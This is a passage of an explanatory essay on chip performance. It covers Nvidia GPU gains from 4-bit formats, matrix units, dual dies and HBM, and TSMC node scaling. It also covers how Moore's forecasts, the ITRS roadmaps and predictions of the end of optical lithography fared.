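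Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. If a group contains only small numbers, its 16 available values lie close together. The software also cuts off extreme values, which introduces large errors in a few numbers but allows finer steps for all the others. Dally says this makes 4 bits almost as good as 6.

Tirumala and Wong report that a language model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 on a multiple-choice exam at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. This is good evidence that some models can run at 4 bits, but it comes from a vendor's test on one exam and doesn't show that training works equally well at that precision.

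The shared scale factor takes 8 bits per 16 numbers, so an NVFP4 number occupies 4.5 bits on average. Memory can therefore hold about 3.6 times as many NVFP4 numbers as 16-bit numbers, and deliver them about 3.6 times as fast. Operations per second don't measure this benefit, which matters a great deal when memory is the bottleneck.

### What a matrix unit saves

For every instruction, a GPU spends energy fetching it, decoding it and collecting the numbers before doing any arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at 45 nm. One 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so about 5% of the energy goes into arithmetic.

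In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third. It performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions with a single overhead of 30 picojoules, plus 110 picojoules for the arithmetic. The energy per operation is 1.1 picojoules, compared with about 16 when each instruction does only one multiplication and one addition. The matrix instruction also needs only 32 numbers for its multiplications, because it uses each number four times, while 64 separate multiplications would need 128.

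The V100, the first chip with these matrix units, drew the same 300 watts as the P100, which makes the units' effect easy to isolate. Nvidia's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017) rates the V100's ordinary units at 15 trillion 32-bit operations per second, up from 10.6 trillion for the P100. That 1.4-fold gain matches the growth in transistors. The 16-bit rate rose 5.7-fold to 120 trillion, so the matrix units contributed a further factor of about 4. All later improvements in operations per transistor per cycle account for only the remaining factor of about 1.7.

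The fourfold gain is smaller than expected from the energy figures alone, because a real chip also uses power for memory and communication. It applies only to matrix multiplication.

### More silicon and wider memory

A lithography machine can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, and a die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) normally has to fit within that area. Nvidia reached this limit in 2017, and its largest dies over three generations measured 815, 826 and 814 square millimetres.

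Blackwell gets around the limit by placing two full-size dies side by side in one package. A link along their shared edge carries 10 terabytes per second, more than the 8 the chip can draw from its memory. The dies also share their cache, so a program can treat them as one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia had sold boards with two dies in the 2010s, but those dies communicated through a much slower switch on the circuit board.

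The fast link is an engineering advance because it makes two dies behave almost like one. But the second die doubles the silicon to pay for and draws about as much power as the first. Dally acknowledged in the lecture that "we kind of cheated a little bit."

Packaging did more for memory bandwidth, which is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. The M40, the P100's predecessor, had 384 wires at 6 billion bits per second each, for a total of 288 gigabytes per second. The P100 had 4,096 wires at only 1.4 billion bits per second, and reached 732 gigabytes per second.

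HBM made so many wires possible. Manufacturers stack memory dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, more than 5,000 per die in the P100's memory. They mount the stacks and the processor on a shared slab of silicon, called an interposer, which can carry much finer wiring than a circuit board. The connections are also short, which saves energy.

The GB300 has 11 times the P100's memory bandwidth because it has eight stacks of HBM instead of four and each wire is about 5.5 times as fast. Rubin uses the next generation of HBM, which has twice as many wires per stack. Most of Rubin's gain in bandwidth over the GB300 comes from that doubling, since each wire is only about 1.4 times as fast at the announced peak of 22 terabytes per second.

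### What new process nodes still deliver

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, publishes the gains it expects from each new process over an older one. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes*, AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. N5 is TSMC's 5 nm process, N3E is the more widely used version of its 3 nm process, and N2 is its 2 nm process.

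| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Logic density | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N7 (7 nm) | 1.8 times | up to +15% | −30% |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6 times | +18% | −32% |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | up to 1.2 times | +10–15% | −25–30% |

The speed and power columns are alternatives, so a designer can take either gain in full or some of each. From N5 to N2, logic density rose by a factor of about 1.9 in roughly five and a half years, whereas Moore's two-year doubling would have raised it by a factor of 6.7. Power at equal speed fell by about half over the two steps. Under Dennard scaling, a single generation cut the energy of each switching event by more than half.

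Logic density is also the measure that shows the most improvement, because SRAM has barely shrunk. By AnandTech's figures, an SRAM cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres in both N5 and N3E. N3, an earlier version of the 3 nm process, made the cell just 5% smaller than in N5. If a chip with half its area in logic and half in SRAM moves from N5 to N3E, the logic shrinks by a factor of 1.6 and the SRAM stays the same size. The whole chip therefore shrinks by only 19%, and SRAM then takes up 62% of it.

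Logic kept shrinking partly because designers saved space around the transistors, for example by using fewer fins per transistor. They had already made most of these savings in SRAM cells. An SRAM cell also relies on closely matched transistors to hold its bit, and as transistors shrink, the random differences between them grow. SRAM density improved somewhat at N2, where TSMC reports about 38 million bits per square millimetre, less than a fifth more than in the 3 nm generation.

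DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM stacks, is hard to shrink for a different reason. Each cell stores its bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge has to be large enough for the chip to detect. As cells shrink, their capacitors have to become taller and thinner to hold the same charge, which makes them increasingly hard to manufacture. DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade.

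Stacking memory dies hides much of this slowdown. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory and the GB300 has 288, an 18-fold increase. The GB300 has twice as many stacks and three times as many dies per stack, which accounts for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 3 comes from more bits per die.

Slow progress in SRAM also affects energy use. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small SRAM nearby, 50 from a large SRAM spread across the chip, and 640 from external DRAM. Multiplying two such numbers takes less than 4 picojoules. If a chip's SRAM can't grow along with its arithmetic capacity, more of the data has to come from external DRAM.

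Chipmakers can also save area without shrinking transistors by moving the power lines to the back of the chip, a method called backside power. In a conventional chip, the power lines and signal wires share the space above the transistors, and the power lines take up a lot of it because thin wires lose more voltage. With backside power, the factory thins the wafer from behind and builds the power lines there. This frees the front for signal wires, so designers can pack circuits more tightly. Current also takes a shorter path to the transistors.

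TSMC expects A16, its first process with power wiring on the back of the wafer, to offer up to 1.10 times the density of an improved version of N2, along with 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power. TSMC aims it at high-performance chips with complicated signal wiring and dense power networks, a description that fits accelerators well. The gain is worthwhile but modest, and it can't be repeated, because the power wiring can move to the back only once.

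### Which sources can chipmakers use again?

Gains from smaller number formats have the clearest limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. If every 16 numbers still shared an 8-bit scale factor, storage per number would fall from 4.5 bits to 2.5 and then to 1.5, so memory would hold three times as many numbers instead of four times as many. Accuracy is the harder problem, since a 2-bit number has only four possible values.

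Dally is more optimistic than Del Sozzo and colleagues, who consider it implausible that gains from narrower formats will continue. He told his Singapore audience that designers can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that there is room for several more doublings, though he expects them to be harder than the move from 32 bits to 16. He added that clever coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. That would reduce the data a chip has to move, but the chip would still have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Del Sozzo and colleagues probably have the better case for arithmetic speed, though Dally may yet be right about memory.

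The overhead that matrix units eliminate is also nearly gone. Dally puts it at about 11% in current GPUs, so removing it would improve efficiency by little more than a tenth. In an experimental AI accelerator he measured, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and most of the rest went into moving and storing data. Even if arithmetic used no energy, that accelerator's efficiency would not quite double.

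Package size and power have more room to grow. A manufacturer could in principle join four or eight dies, but each one adds silicon, heat and another chance of a faulty connection. Repeating the last nine years' growth in power would bring a single package to about 6,500 watts. Buyers would have to pay for the electricity and cooling, so these methods raise speed per chip far more than speed per dollar or per joule.

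Rubin is an early test of what happens without a major new trick. Like Blackwell, it has two full-size dies, and its fastest format is still 4 bits. Its 336 billion transistors are 1.6 times as many as the GB300's, and its 16-bit rate is also 1.6 times as high. The gains at 4 and 8 bits were larger, partly because Nvidia redesigned the matrix units to process twice as much data per cycle.

One reading of this history is that the industry normally advances by substitution. In Moore's 1975 accounts, finer lines supplied five of the sixteen doublings since 1959, or 31%. From the P100 to the GB300, density supplied 34% of the doublings when both chips use 16-bit numbers, and 25% when the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers. The comparison is loose, because Moore counted components rather than operations, but it suggests that shrinking was never the only source of gains. Forecasts of chip performance based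 on transistor dimensions alone will tend to be too low.

Moore's paper also supports the other reading, that one-off gains have been hiding a slowdown. Moore halved his forecast growth rate because his largest source of gains was nearly used up. Gains in logic density now shrink with each node, and matrix units, the second die and 4-bit numbers have already made their largest contributions. Even Dally sees diminishing returns from process technology. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes his reason for optimism: "I think cleverness will continue pushing us forward."

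Transistors are shrinking more slowly, and most of the individual substitutes can't be repeated at the same scale. It is unclear whether engineers will keep finding new ones. Their past success is some evidence that they will, but it is little guide to how large the next gains will be. A pessimistic floor assumes that density is the only source of gains left. If density kept its average pace from the P100 to the GB300, 16-bit speed would grow about 2.5-fold in five years, compared with the recent 14-fold. At the slower pace from N5 to N2, it would grow about 1.8-fold.

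## Did the industry outrun its own roadmaps?

In the late 1990s, chipmakers reached new line widths about two years before the dates in their own published plan. But Gordon Moore's forecasts were mostly somewhat too high, and predictions that Moore's law would end were right or wrong depending on what they said would end.

### Moore's forecasts

In 1965 Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would grow from about 60 to about 60,000 in ten years. "I thought that was pretty wild," he recalled in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*. When he checked in 1975, the chips introduced since 1965 were close to his projection.

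The highest point on Moore's chart was a 16-kilobit charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores bits as packets of charge and passes them from cell to cell. Moore counted it as 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast, so even his best example was about a year late. It was also untypical, because the mainstream memory chip was DRAM, and the first 16-kilobit DRAM didn't go into production until 1976. The 4-kilobit DRAMs in general use in 1975 had about 8,000 components, if each bit takes a transistor and a capacitor. By that count, the number of components had doubled every 17 months instead of every 12, and the forecast was about seven times too high.

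The DRAM count seems fairer. Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, and a chip in mass production is a better guide to that number than a design that soon disappeared from the market.

Moore's 1975 revision, from doubling every year to doubling every two years, was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would start. Moore (2006) explained in *Moore's Law at 40* that he "knew too much": Intel had CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits in development, so he expected annual doubling to continue until about 1980. Then engineers discovered that stray alpha particles from the packaging material could erase bits, and that CCDs were especially vulnerable. Intel never sold the larger ones, and growth slowed immediately. The five extra years of annual doubling made his forecast for 1980 nearly six times too high.

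Mollick (2006) thinks the reputation of Moore's law is better than its record, since Moore had to revise it after only ten years. That is a fair criticism of the first decade, but the revised rate has held up well. Doubling every two years from 32,000 components in 1975 gives about 760 billion in 2024. Nvidia's B200 had 208 billion transistors that year, so the average doubling time over those 49 years was about 26 months. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors, which would put the industry ahead of the rule, but that chip takes up most of a wafer.

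Moore also misjudged other people's forecasts. At a conference in New York in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year in about ten years, which Moore thought perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer. Moore and his colleagues were struggling to make a handful, and thought this ridiculous. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole world would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000.

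Knowles's forecast about manufacturing was right, and Hogan's was close if one allows for inflation and larger wafers. Haggerty's forecast of how many gates people would want to buy was far too low.

### The roadmaps of the 1990s

In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought together about 200 people from companies, universities and government, with Moore as chair, to work out what chipmaking would need over the next fifteen years. A second group updated the plan in 1994 as the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). The group assumed chips would become four times as complex every three years. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that many experts challenged this assumption because the pace would be hard to maintain. But nobody could agree on a slower pace, so the group kept the original assumption.

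Shrinking line widths was supposed to supply only part of the fourfold increase. Line widths would fall to 0.7 times their previous value every three years, doubling density. In the 1992 roadmap, larger chips were to supply another factor of about 1.5, and tighter memory cells were to supply the rest.

Chipmakers then took each 0.7-fold step in two years instead of three. Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, gives the dates as 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1997 and 180 nm in 1999. At that pace, six years contain three steps instead of two. If each step divides the line width by exactly √2, then after six years:

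planned: 350 / (√2)² = 175 nm

faster cycle: 350 / (√2)³ ≈ 124 nm

A component's area is proportional to the square of its width, and (175/124)² is about 2, so after six years the faster cycle gives about twice the density of the slower one.

Chipmakers advanced faster than a plan that many experts had considered too fast. Over the next several years, the committees moved its dates earlier. From 1998 they included members from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The table shows the dates that successive editions gave for each dimension, measured from 1999 on by the half-pitch of DRAM chips.

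| Edition | 180 nm | 130 nm | 100 nm | 70 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 1999 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 2001 | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
| 2003 | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2006 |

Between 1994 and 2001, the expected date for 100 nm became four years earlier, but the roadmap committee kept treating the recent speed as temporary. During the 1998 update, its members noticed that chipmakers were at least a year ahead of the 1997 edition and discussed whether the cycle had shortened to two years. The 1999 edition recorded the early arrival of 180 nm but returned to three-year steps after it. Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the committee, told Burggraaf that the years since 1995 had been "exceptional years" and that the pace was unlikely to last. One reason was that a change of light source in lithography had gone unusually smoothly.

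The committee had to correct itself again within a year, when the 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (ITRS, 2000), moved 130 nm from 2002 to 2001. All three scenarios the committee was considering for the years after that assumed a three-year cycle, as did the 2001 edition. Andrew Kahng, who chaired its design group, seems to have noticed the pattern. His summer school slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), list the expected return to a three-year cycle and add, "so we have said before".

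ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) moved some dates later, based on new data that DRAM manufacturers supplied under a stricter definition of production. A factory had to ship 10,000 chips a month, a second company had to follow within three months, and customers had to have qualified the product. By this definition, 350 nm still arrived in 1995, but 250 nm arrived in 1998, 180 nm in 2000 and 130 nm in 2002.

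The committee interpreted this as a two-year cycle that had started a year late. That fits the last two steps, but the first took three years, so the average from 1995 to 2002 was 2.3 years per step. At 130 nm the industry was two years ahead of the 1994 plan, instead of the three years implied by the 2001 edition, and its density was about 1.6 times the planned figure. Part of the apparent acceleration came from a loose definition of production.

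Despite these data, the committee projected a three-year cycle to 2018, which meant line widths would shrink by 11% a year, down from about 16%. The ITRS acknowledged that its dates kept going out of date partly because companies used them as targets to beat. Moore described the same behaviour from Intel's perspective, saying that once chipmakers recognised the three-year pattern, they moved to two years to get ahead of each other.

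In 1991, about a hundred representatives of industry, universities and government drew up a plan called MicroTech 2000. It was meant to put American chipmakers roughly a generation ahead of the forecasts of the time, with 180 nm in 1998 and 120 nm in 2000. People in the industry generally thought it feasible but weren't sure it was worth the money. By either set of dates, the industry moved more slowly than this crash programme called for but faster than the 1994 consensus.

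The industry fell short of its roadmaps in some respects. The 1992 roadmap projected that DRAM chips in 2004 would hold 4 gigabits on 700 square millimetres. The 2003 edition gives 1 gigabit on 110 square millimetres for the same year. The memory was therefore about 1.6 times as dense as planned, but each chip held only a quarter as many bits, because manufacturers kept their chips small. The comparison is rough, since the older figures partly describe chips at the start of production. In components per chip, the measure Moore's law originally used, the industry fell behind the same roadmap that it was beating on dimensions. The roadmaps were also much too optimistic about clock rates.

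ITRS editions after 2003 are harder to check against actual progress by node, because node names had stopped describing dimensions. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* concludes that older ITRS forecasts had new nodes arriving slightly later than they did, but a comparison that treats node names as actual dimensions overstates the industry's progress.

### Predictions that Moore's law would end

The end of Moore's law could mean that transistors stop shrinking, or only that density takes longer than two years to double. Most of the scores depend on which meaning is used. Transistors are still shrinking in 2026, but on Nvidia's largest chips, density has doubled only about every 3.8 years since 2016, and transistor counts have also fallen behind Moore's rate.

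Reporters often asked Gordon Moore how long Moore's law would last, and his answers include four dated forecasts. In February 2003 he considered another decade "probably straightforward", according to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003). *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* reports that in 2005 he gave it 10 to 20 years because transistors were approaching the size of atoms. CDRinfo's *Moore Muses on End of His Own Law* (2007) puts his estimate at 10 to 15 years. In 2009 he told an interviewer that silicon had "maybe five" good years left, according to Silicon UK's *Prediction Accurate, 44 Years Later*. Moore's predicted end date thus moved at least three years closer between 2007 and 2009, contrary to the common joke that the end of Moore's law is always ten years away.

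Other forecasters named a more specific limit. Gargini told Burggraaf that the traditional materials of the transistor's gate, in use since the 1960s, would need replacing after 2005. Solid State Technology (2001) expected gate length to reach fundamental limits in six years. Robert Colwell of DARPA, the US military's research agency, predicted that density would stop doubling every two years at the 7 nm node, in 2020 or, at the latest, 2022. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, found him more convincing than most. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks declared the law over after fifty years, arguing that the parts of a transistor had become too small to halve again. The computer scientist John Shalf, quoted by SemiAnalysis, expected progress from the old source to level off by 2025. The physicist James Powell, cited by Analytics India Magazine,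 used the uncertainty principle to predict a limit in 2036.

Some forecasters also expected progress to continue. A 2008 column in a magazine for optical engineers, SPIE's *Fab Future*, predicted that Moore's law would last at least another eight to ten years, though "in a different form". *Intel's Bohr sees at least 10 more years of scaling* (McGrath, 2012) reports that Mark Bohr saw a clear path into the 2020s.

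| Forecast | Claim | Date named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargini, 2000 | Traditional gate materials reach their limit | after 2005 | Right |
| Solid State Technology, 2001 | Gate length reaches its limits | 2007 | About right |
| Moore, 2003 | Moore's law continues | at least 2013 | Right |
| Moore, 2005 | Moore's law ends | 2015–2025 | Right for two-year doubling, wrong for shrinking |
| Moore, 2007 | Moore's law ends | 2017–2022 | Right for two-year doubling, wrong for shrinking |
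| SPIE column, 2008 | Moore's law continues in another form | at least 2016–2018 | Right |
| Moore, 2009 | Silicon stops improving | about 2014 | Wrong |
| Bohr, 2012 | Transistors keep shrinking | at least 2022 | Right |
| Colwell, 2013 | Two-year doubling of density ends, at 7 nm | 2020–2022 | Right about the pace, wrong about the node |
| Brooks | Moore's law is over | about 2015 | Right for two-year doubling, wrong for shrinking |
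| Shalf, 2020 | Progress from shrinking flattens | 2025 | Slower, but not flat |
| Powell | Moore's law is obsolete | 2036 | Not yet due |

Both of the scored forecasts about gates correctly identified a limit on one dimension or material, but the industry found other ways to raise density. Manufacturers switched to new gate materials, starting with Intel in 2007, and chips kept improving. Gargini had expected both, and said that circuit designers would probably not even notice the switch. The 2001 roadmap scheduled a gate length of 25 nm for 2007, but Intel's 2011 chips still had gates 26 nm long.

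Several of the pessimists were right to within a few years if judged by the two-year doubling, although all of them look wrong if judged by whether transistors stopped shrinking. The optimists look worse when judged by the doubling. A 2022 guest article in SemiAnalysis quotes Philip Wong of TSMC as insisting that Moore's law was not even slowing down, but TSMC's own logic density has fallen well behind the two-year rate since its 5 nm process. The same article quotes Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, as predicting that the company would match or beat Moore's law for a decade, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that this was no longer possible. In 2023 *The Economist* described the law as "at once dead and alive", as quoted in The Chip Letter.

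These scores don't add up to a success rate, because nobody has a complete list of the predictions. The people who collect them mostly work in the industry and enjoy the failures, which make better conference stories than an accurate remark like Gargini's about gate materials. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the analyst Dan Hutcheson puts his personal record on the question at "38:0". The SemiAnalysis article, sponsored by a chip-equipment maker, claims that predictions of the end "never came to pass", then describes how the law faltered around 2005 and again around 2020. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* retells premature announcements from 1977 and 1986 of the death of optical lithography.

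Even a complete list of failed forecasts would be weak evidence about the future. A forecast that growth will end by a given year fails if growth lasts longer, so failures accumulate until growth ends. Hutcheson's 38 wins would be the same whether Moore's law had fifty years left or one. The table is also biased, because a third of its rows come from one man and reporters mostly quote people who are already famous.

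## Why was the end of optical lithography predicted decades too early?

The calculation behind one failed forecast survives. In 1977 specialists began to announce that optical lithography, the printing of chip patterns with visible or ultraviolet light, would soon reach its limit. They used a standard optics formula to put that limit at about 1.4 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Thirty years later, manufacturers could buy machines that used light to print lines nearly forty times finer. The formula was right, and engineers still use it, but the specialists had put the wrong numbers into it.

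Rebecca Henderson, then at MIT, reconstructed the forecast in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), drawing on a two-year study of the companies that built lithography machines. She collected the development costs and sales of every product from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. She also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior engineer on each project where possible, and sent them written histories to correct.

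### The calculation

The finest pattern that a machine can print is given by the Rayleigh formula:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. In air it equals the sine of the angle between the edge of the cone and its centre line, so it can't exceed 1. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and how tightly the factory controls its process. A smaller result means finer lines.

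In the late 1970s, specialists took k1 to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167. The machines used mercury lamps with a wavelength of 436 nm, so the formula gave

1 × 436 / 0.167 ≈ 2,600 nm, or 2.6 µm

Shorter wavelengths seemed to be the only way to improve on this, and the specialists doubted that machines could use light much below 240 nm. That gave the supposed limit:

1 × 240 / 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nm, or 1.44 µm

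(Henderson calls the 240 nm light the "i-line", but mercury's i-line is at 365 nm.) Chipmakers would need finer lines than that before the end of the 1980s, and the specialists expected X-rays or electron beams to replace optical lithography.

Why not just build a wider lens? The objection was that a wider lens has a shallower focus:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Here k2 is 0.5, and the depth of focus is how far the wafer's surface can stray from the ideal plane before the image blurs. Doubling the aperture makes the lines half as wide but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to leave a margin for uneven wafers and imprecise machines. With k1 = 1, that condition fixes the aperture:

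0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture

aperture = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

The wavelength cancels out, so no change of light source could raise the limit. The 3 represents how much room for error a chip factory needed around 1980, so the limit does not follow from optics alone.

### How the numbers moved

By the early 1990s, the leading factories had learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution by putting more and more effort into keeping the wafer flat and in focus. Replacing the 3 with a 1 in the equation above raises the permitted aperture from 0.167 to 0.5.

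The dominant machine of the late 1970s, the scanning projection aligner, formed its image with curved mirrors, and its designers could hardly raise its numerical aperture above 0.167. The stepper, which came onto the market in 1978, used glass lenses and exposed the wafer one small area at a time. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the business in the early 1980s and designed lenses that their Western rivals took years to match.

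Meanwhile better resists, masks and process control brought k1 down to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.5 and the same 240 nm light, the formula now gives

1 × 240 / 0.5 = 480 nm

0.5 × 240 / 0.5 = 240 nm

The second result is six times finer than the supposed limit, with no change in the wavelength at all.

Henderson was arguing against a popular theory that every technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a natural limit and a successor takes over. In lithography the limit kept moving, because it depended on lenses, resists and the chipmakers' skill as well as on the wavelength of light. Lithography still seemed to fit the theory well, since each improvement took more research than the last. Henderson thinks the experts couldn't see that the limit could move because they had spent years refining one design and mistook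 the current limits of its components for physical limits.

She adds that the theory would have looked correct if X-ray lithography had been ready on time. Historians would then have said that optical lithography ran out of usable wavelengths, and the formula would have seemed to confirm this.

The evidence is strong on how the numbers changed but weaker on what the experts were thinking, because Henderson did her interviews in 1987 and 1988, a decade after the first predictions, when everyone knew those predictions had failed. She also chose the case because the forecasts failed, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

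Henderson's paper also reports the next forecast. By 1994, industry experts put the limit of optical lithography at around 0.2 µm, which at the pace of the time meant that a successor would take over at the leading edge within three to four years. Henderson rightly warned against that kind of reasoning. When she returned to the subject in *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments* (Henderson, 1997), optical lithography was still the tool of choice for the most advanced chips, and it went on to pass 0.2 µm without a successor.

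### The bets on X-rays and electron beams

The forecasts led to spending on X-ray lithography. According to AIP's 1991 article *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*, researchers began working on X-rays because they believed light would stop being useful at about 1 µm. By 1991, factories were using light to print lines narrower than 0.8 µm.

X-rays have a wavelength of around 1 nm, so in principle resolution is not a problem. But no lens can focus them the way glass focuses light. Developers instead placed a mask a few tens of micrometres above the wafer and used the X-rays to cast its shadow. The shadow was the same size as the mask pattern, so the mask needed features as fine as the chip's, carried on a very thin membrane. An optical stepper's mask can be five times larger than the printed pattern, which makes it far easier to produce.

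The best source of X-rays was a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons, making them radiate. Japanese companies told American visitors that a ring cost $20–25 million. Japan already had six rings for lithography in 1991, and a consortium of 13 Japanese companies had a $100 million budget, mostly from the government. IBM put the cost of its own X-ray facility in New York State at about $100 million. Henderson puts IBM's whole investment in X-ray lithography at over a billion dollars, which presumably includes decades of research as well as the facility.

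IBM got X-ray lithography to work. In *IBM advanced lithography facility* (Lesoine and Leavey, 1998), two of its engineers reported that the synchrotron was available 99% of the time, and that test memory circuits had about the same yield as circuits printed with light. They still considered X-rays the most likely successor to optical lithography. But the method was awkward. Printing 70 nm lines required a gap of just 10 µm between mask and wafer, and the engineers occasionally found particles 30 µm high. One could ruin a mask, so they built a laser to blast particles off.

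An electron beam can draw extremely fine lines directly on the wafer without a mask, but it is slow because it has to trace the features one after another. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) puts the time for one wafer at up to ten hours. By AIP's figures, an optical machine could expose thirty to fifty wafers an hour. Electron beams became the standard way to make masks, where speed matters less.

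Bell Labs developed a compromise called SCALPEL, which projected electrons through a mask. Semiconductor Digest reported that SCALPEL won a straw poll among five candidate successors to optical lithography at an industry meeting in late 1997, although X-rays were the most developed. ASML's *Joint development agreement announced to advance SCALPEL lithography* (1999) listed Lucent, Motorola, Samsung and Texas Instruments among its backers. Resor (2002) reported in *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit* that the industry had dropped SCALPEL, X-rays and ion beams by mid-2002.

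Observers disagree about why X-ray lithography failed. SemiWiki, a trade blog, blames the synchrotron and the full-size mask, but above all the false belief that optical lithography could not print features below 0.25 µm. Adner and Kapoor put more weight on the problems of X-ray lithography itself, especially its masks and resists. The two explanations reinforce each other, because each year of delay with the masks gave optical lithography another year to improve, and X-ray masks then had to meet a finer resolution. Henderson notes that developers designed the first X-ray machines for lines of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 a replacement for optical machines had to print lines of about 0.1 µm.

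Conversely, trouble with a successor could send money back to the older machines, so their limit depended partly on how badly the industry needed to extend it. In the MicroTech 2000 plan of 1991, lithography with 248 nm lasers was expected to stop at 250 nm in 1996. The next generation, with 193 nm lasers, then ran into long delays because nobody had a suitable resist. Adner and Kapoor describe how the industry moved research effort back to the 248 nm machines. The expected limit fell to 150 nm in the 1997 roadmap and 130 nm in the 1999 roadmap, and manufacturers reached 130 nm in 2001.

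### The same formula after 1994

Resor recalls that in 1998 the industry expected optical lithography to end after the 130 nm generation. Four years later, machines with 248 nm lasers were printing lines of 110 nm, and those with 193 nm lasers were printing 90 nm. Although 248 nm is slightly longer than the 240 nm wavelength in the old calculation, the 110 nm lines were 13 times finer than that calculation's limit of 1.44 µm.

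The next step was supposed to be light at 157 nm. Resor named it as the most likely choice for the 45 nm generation, due in 2007, although he listed unsolved problems with the lenses, resists and mask covers. The industry did not overcome these problems, and by 2004 it had put the 157 nm machines on hold (Brueck 2004, *Optical litho*).

Chipmakers instead got finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The numerical aperture is limited to 1 only in air. A liquid raises that limit by a factor equal to its refractive index, which for water at 193 nm is about 1.44. ASML, the Dutch company that now dominates the market for lithography machines, raised the aperture from 0.93 to 1.2 in one step. Its announcement, *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005), called the old limit of 1 a "perceived" barrier. Immersion machines later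 reached 1.35.

By then k1 was also close to its floor, which is a real physical limit. Evenly spaced lines split light into several beams, which spread farther apart as the lines get closer together. The lens has to collect at least two of these beams to recreate the lines. With tilted illumination, the two beams can pass through opposite edges of the lens, but if the lines are any closer together, one beam misses it. At that limit, the half-pitch is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, so k1 = 0.25.

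The table compares the old forecast with the machines that followed. The k1 column shows the value that the other figures imply, and the last column shows the resolution at k1 = 0.25.

| Machine | Wavelength, nm | Aperture | k1 | Resolution, nm | Physical limit, nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 | 359 |
| 248 nm laser, 2002 | 248 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 110 | 78 |
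| 193 nm immersion, 2007 | 193 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 36.5 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 | 10 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 | 6 |

The figure of 36.5 nm comes from *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). Compared with the 2.6 µm of the late 1970s, it is a 72-fold improvement, and the formula splits it neatly:

2.3 (wavelength) × 8.1 (aperture) × 3.9 (k1) ≈ 72

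The specialists of 1977 had considered only the wavelength, which turned out to be the least important of the three.

Immersion with 193 nm light was then almost exactly at its limit, and it has stayed there. Chips kept shrinking because the formula limits how closely a machine can space lines in one exposure, not how narrow a single line can be. In Brueck's example of a way around this limit, a factory prints lines 22 nm wide, repeating every 90 nm, and stores the pattern in a layer on the wafer. It then prints the same kind of pattern again, shifted by 45 nm, so the new lines fall in the gaps. The result has twice as many lines as any single exposure could produce.

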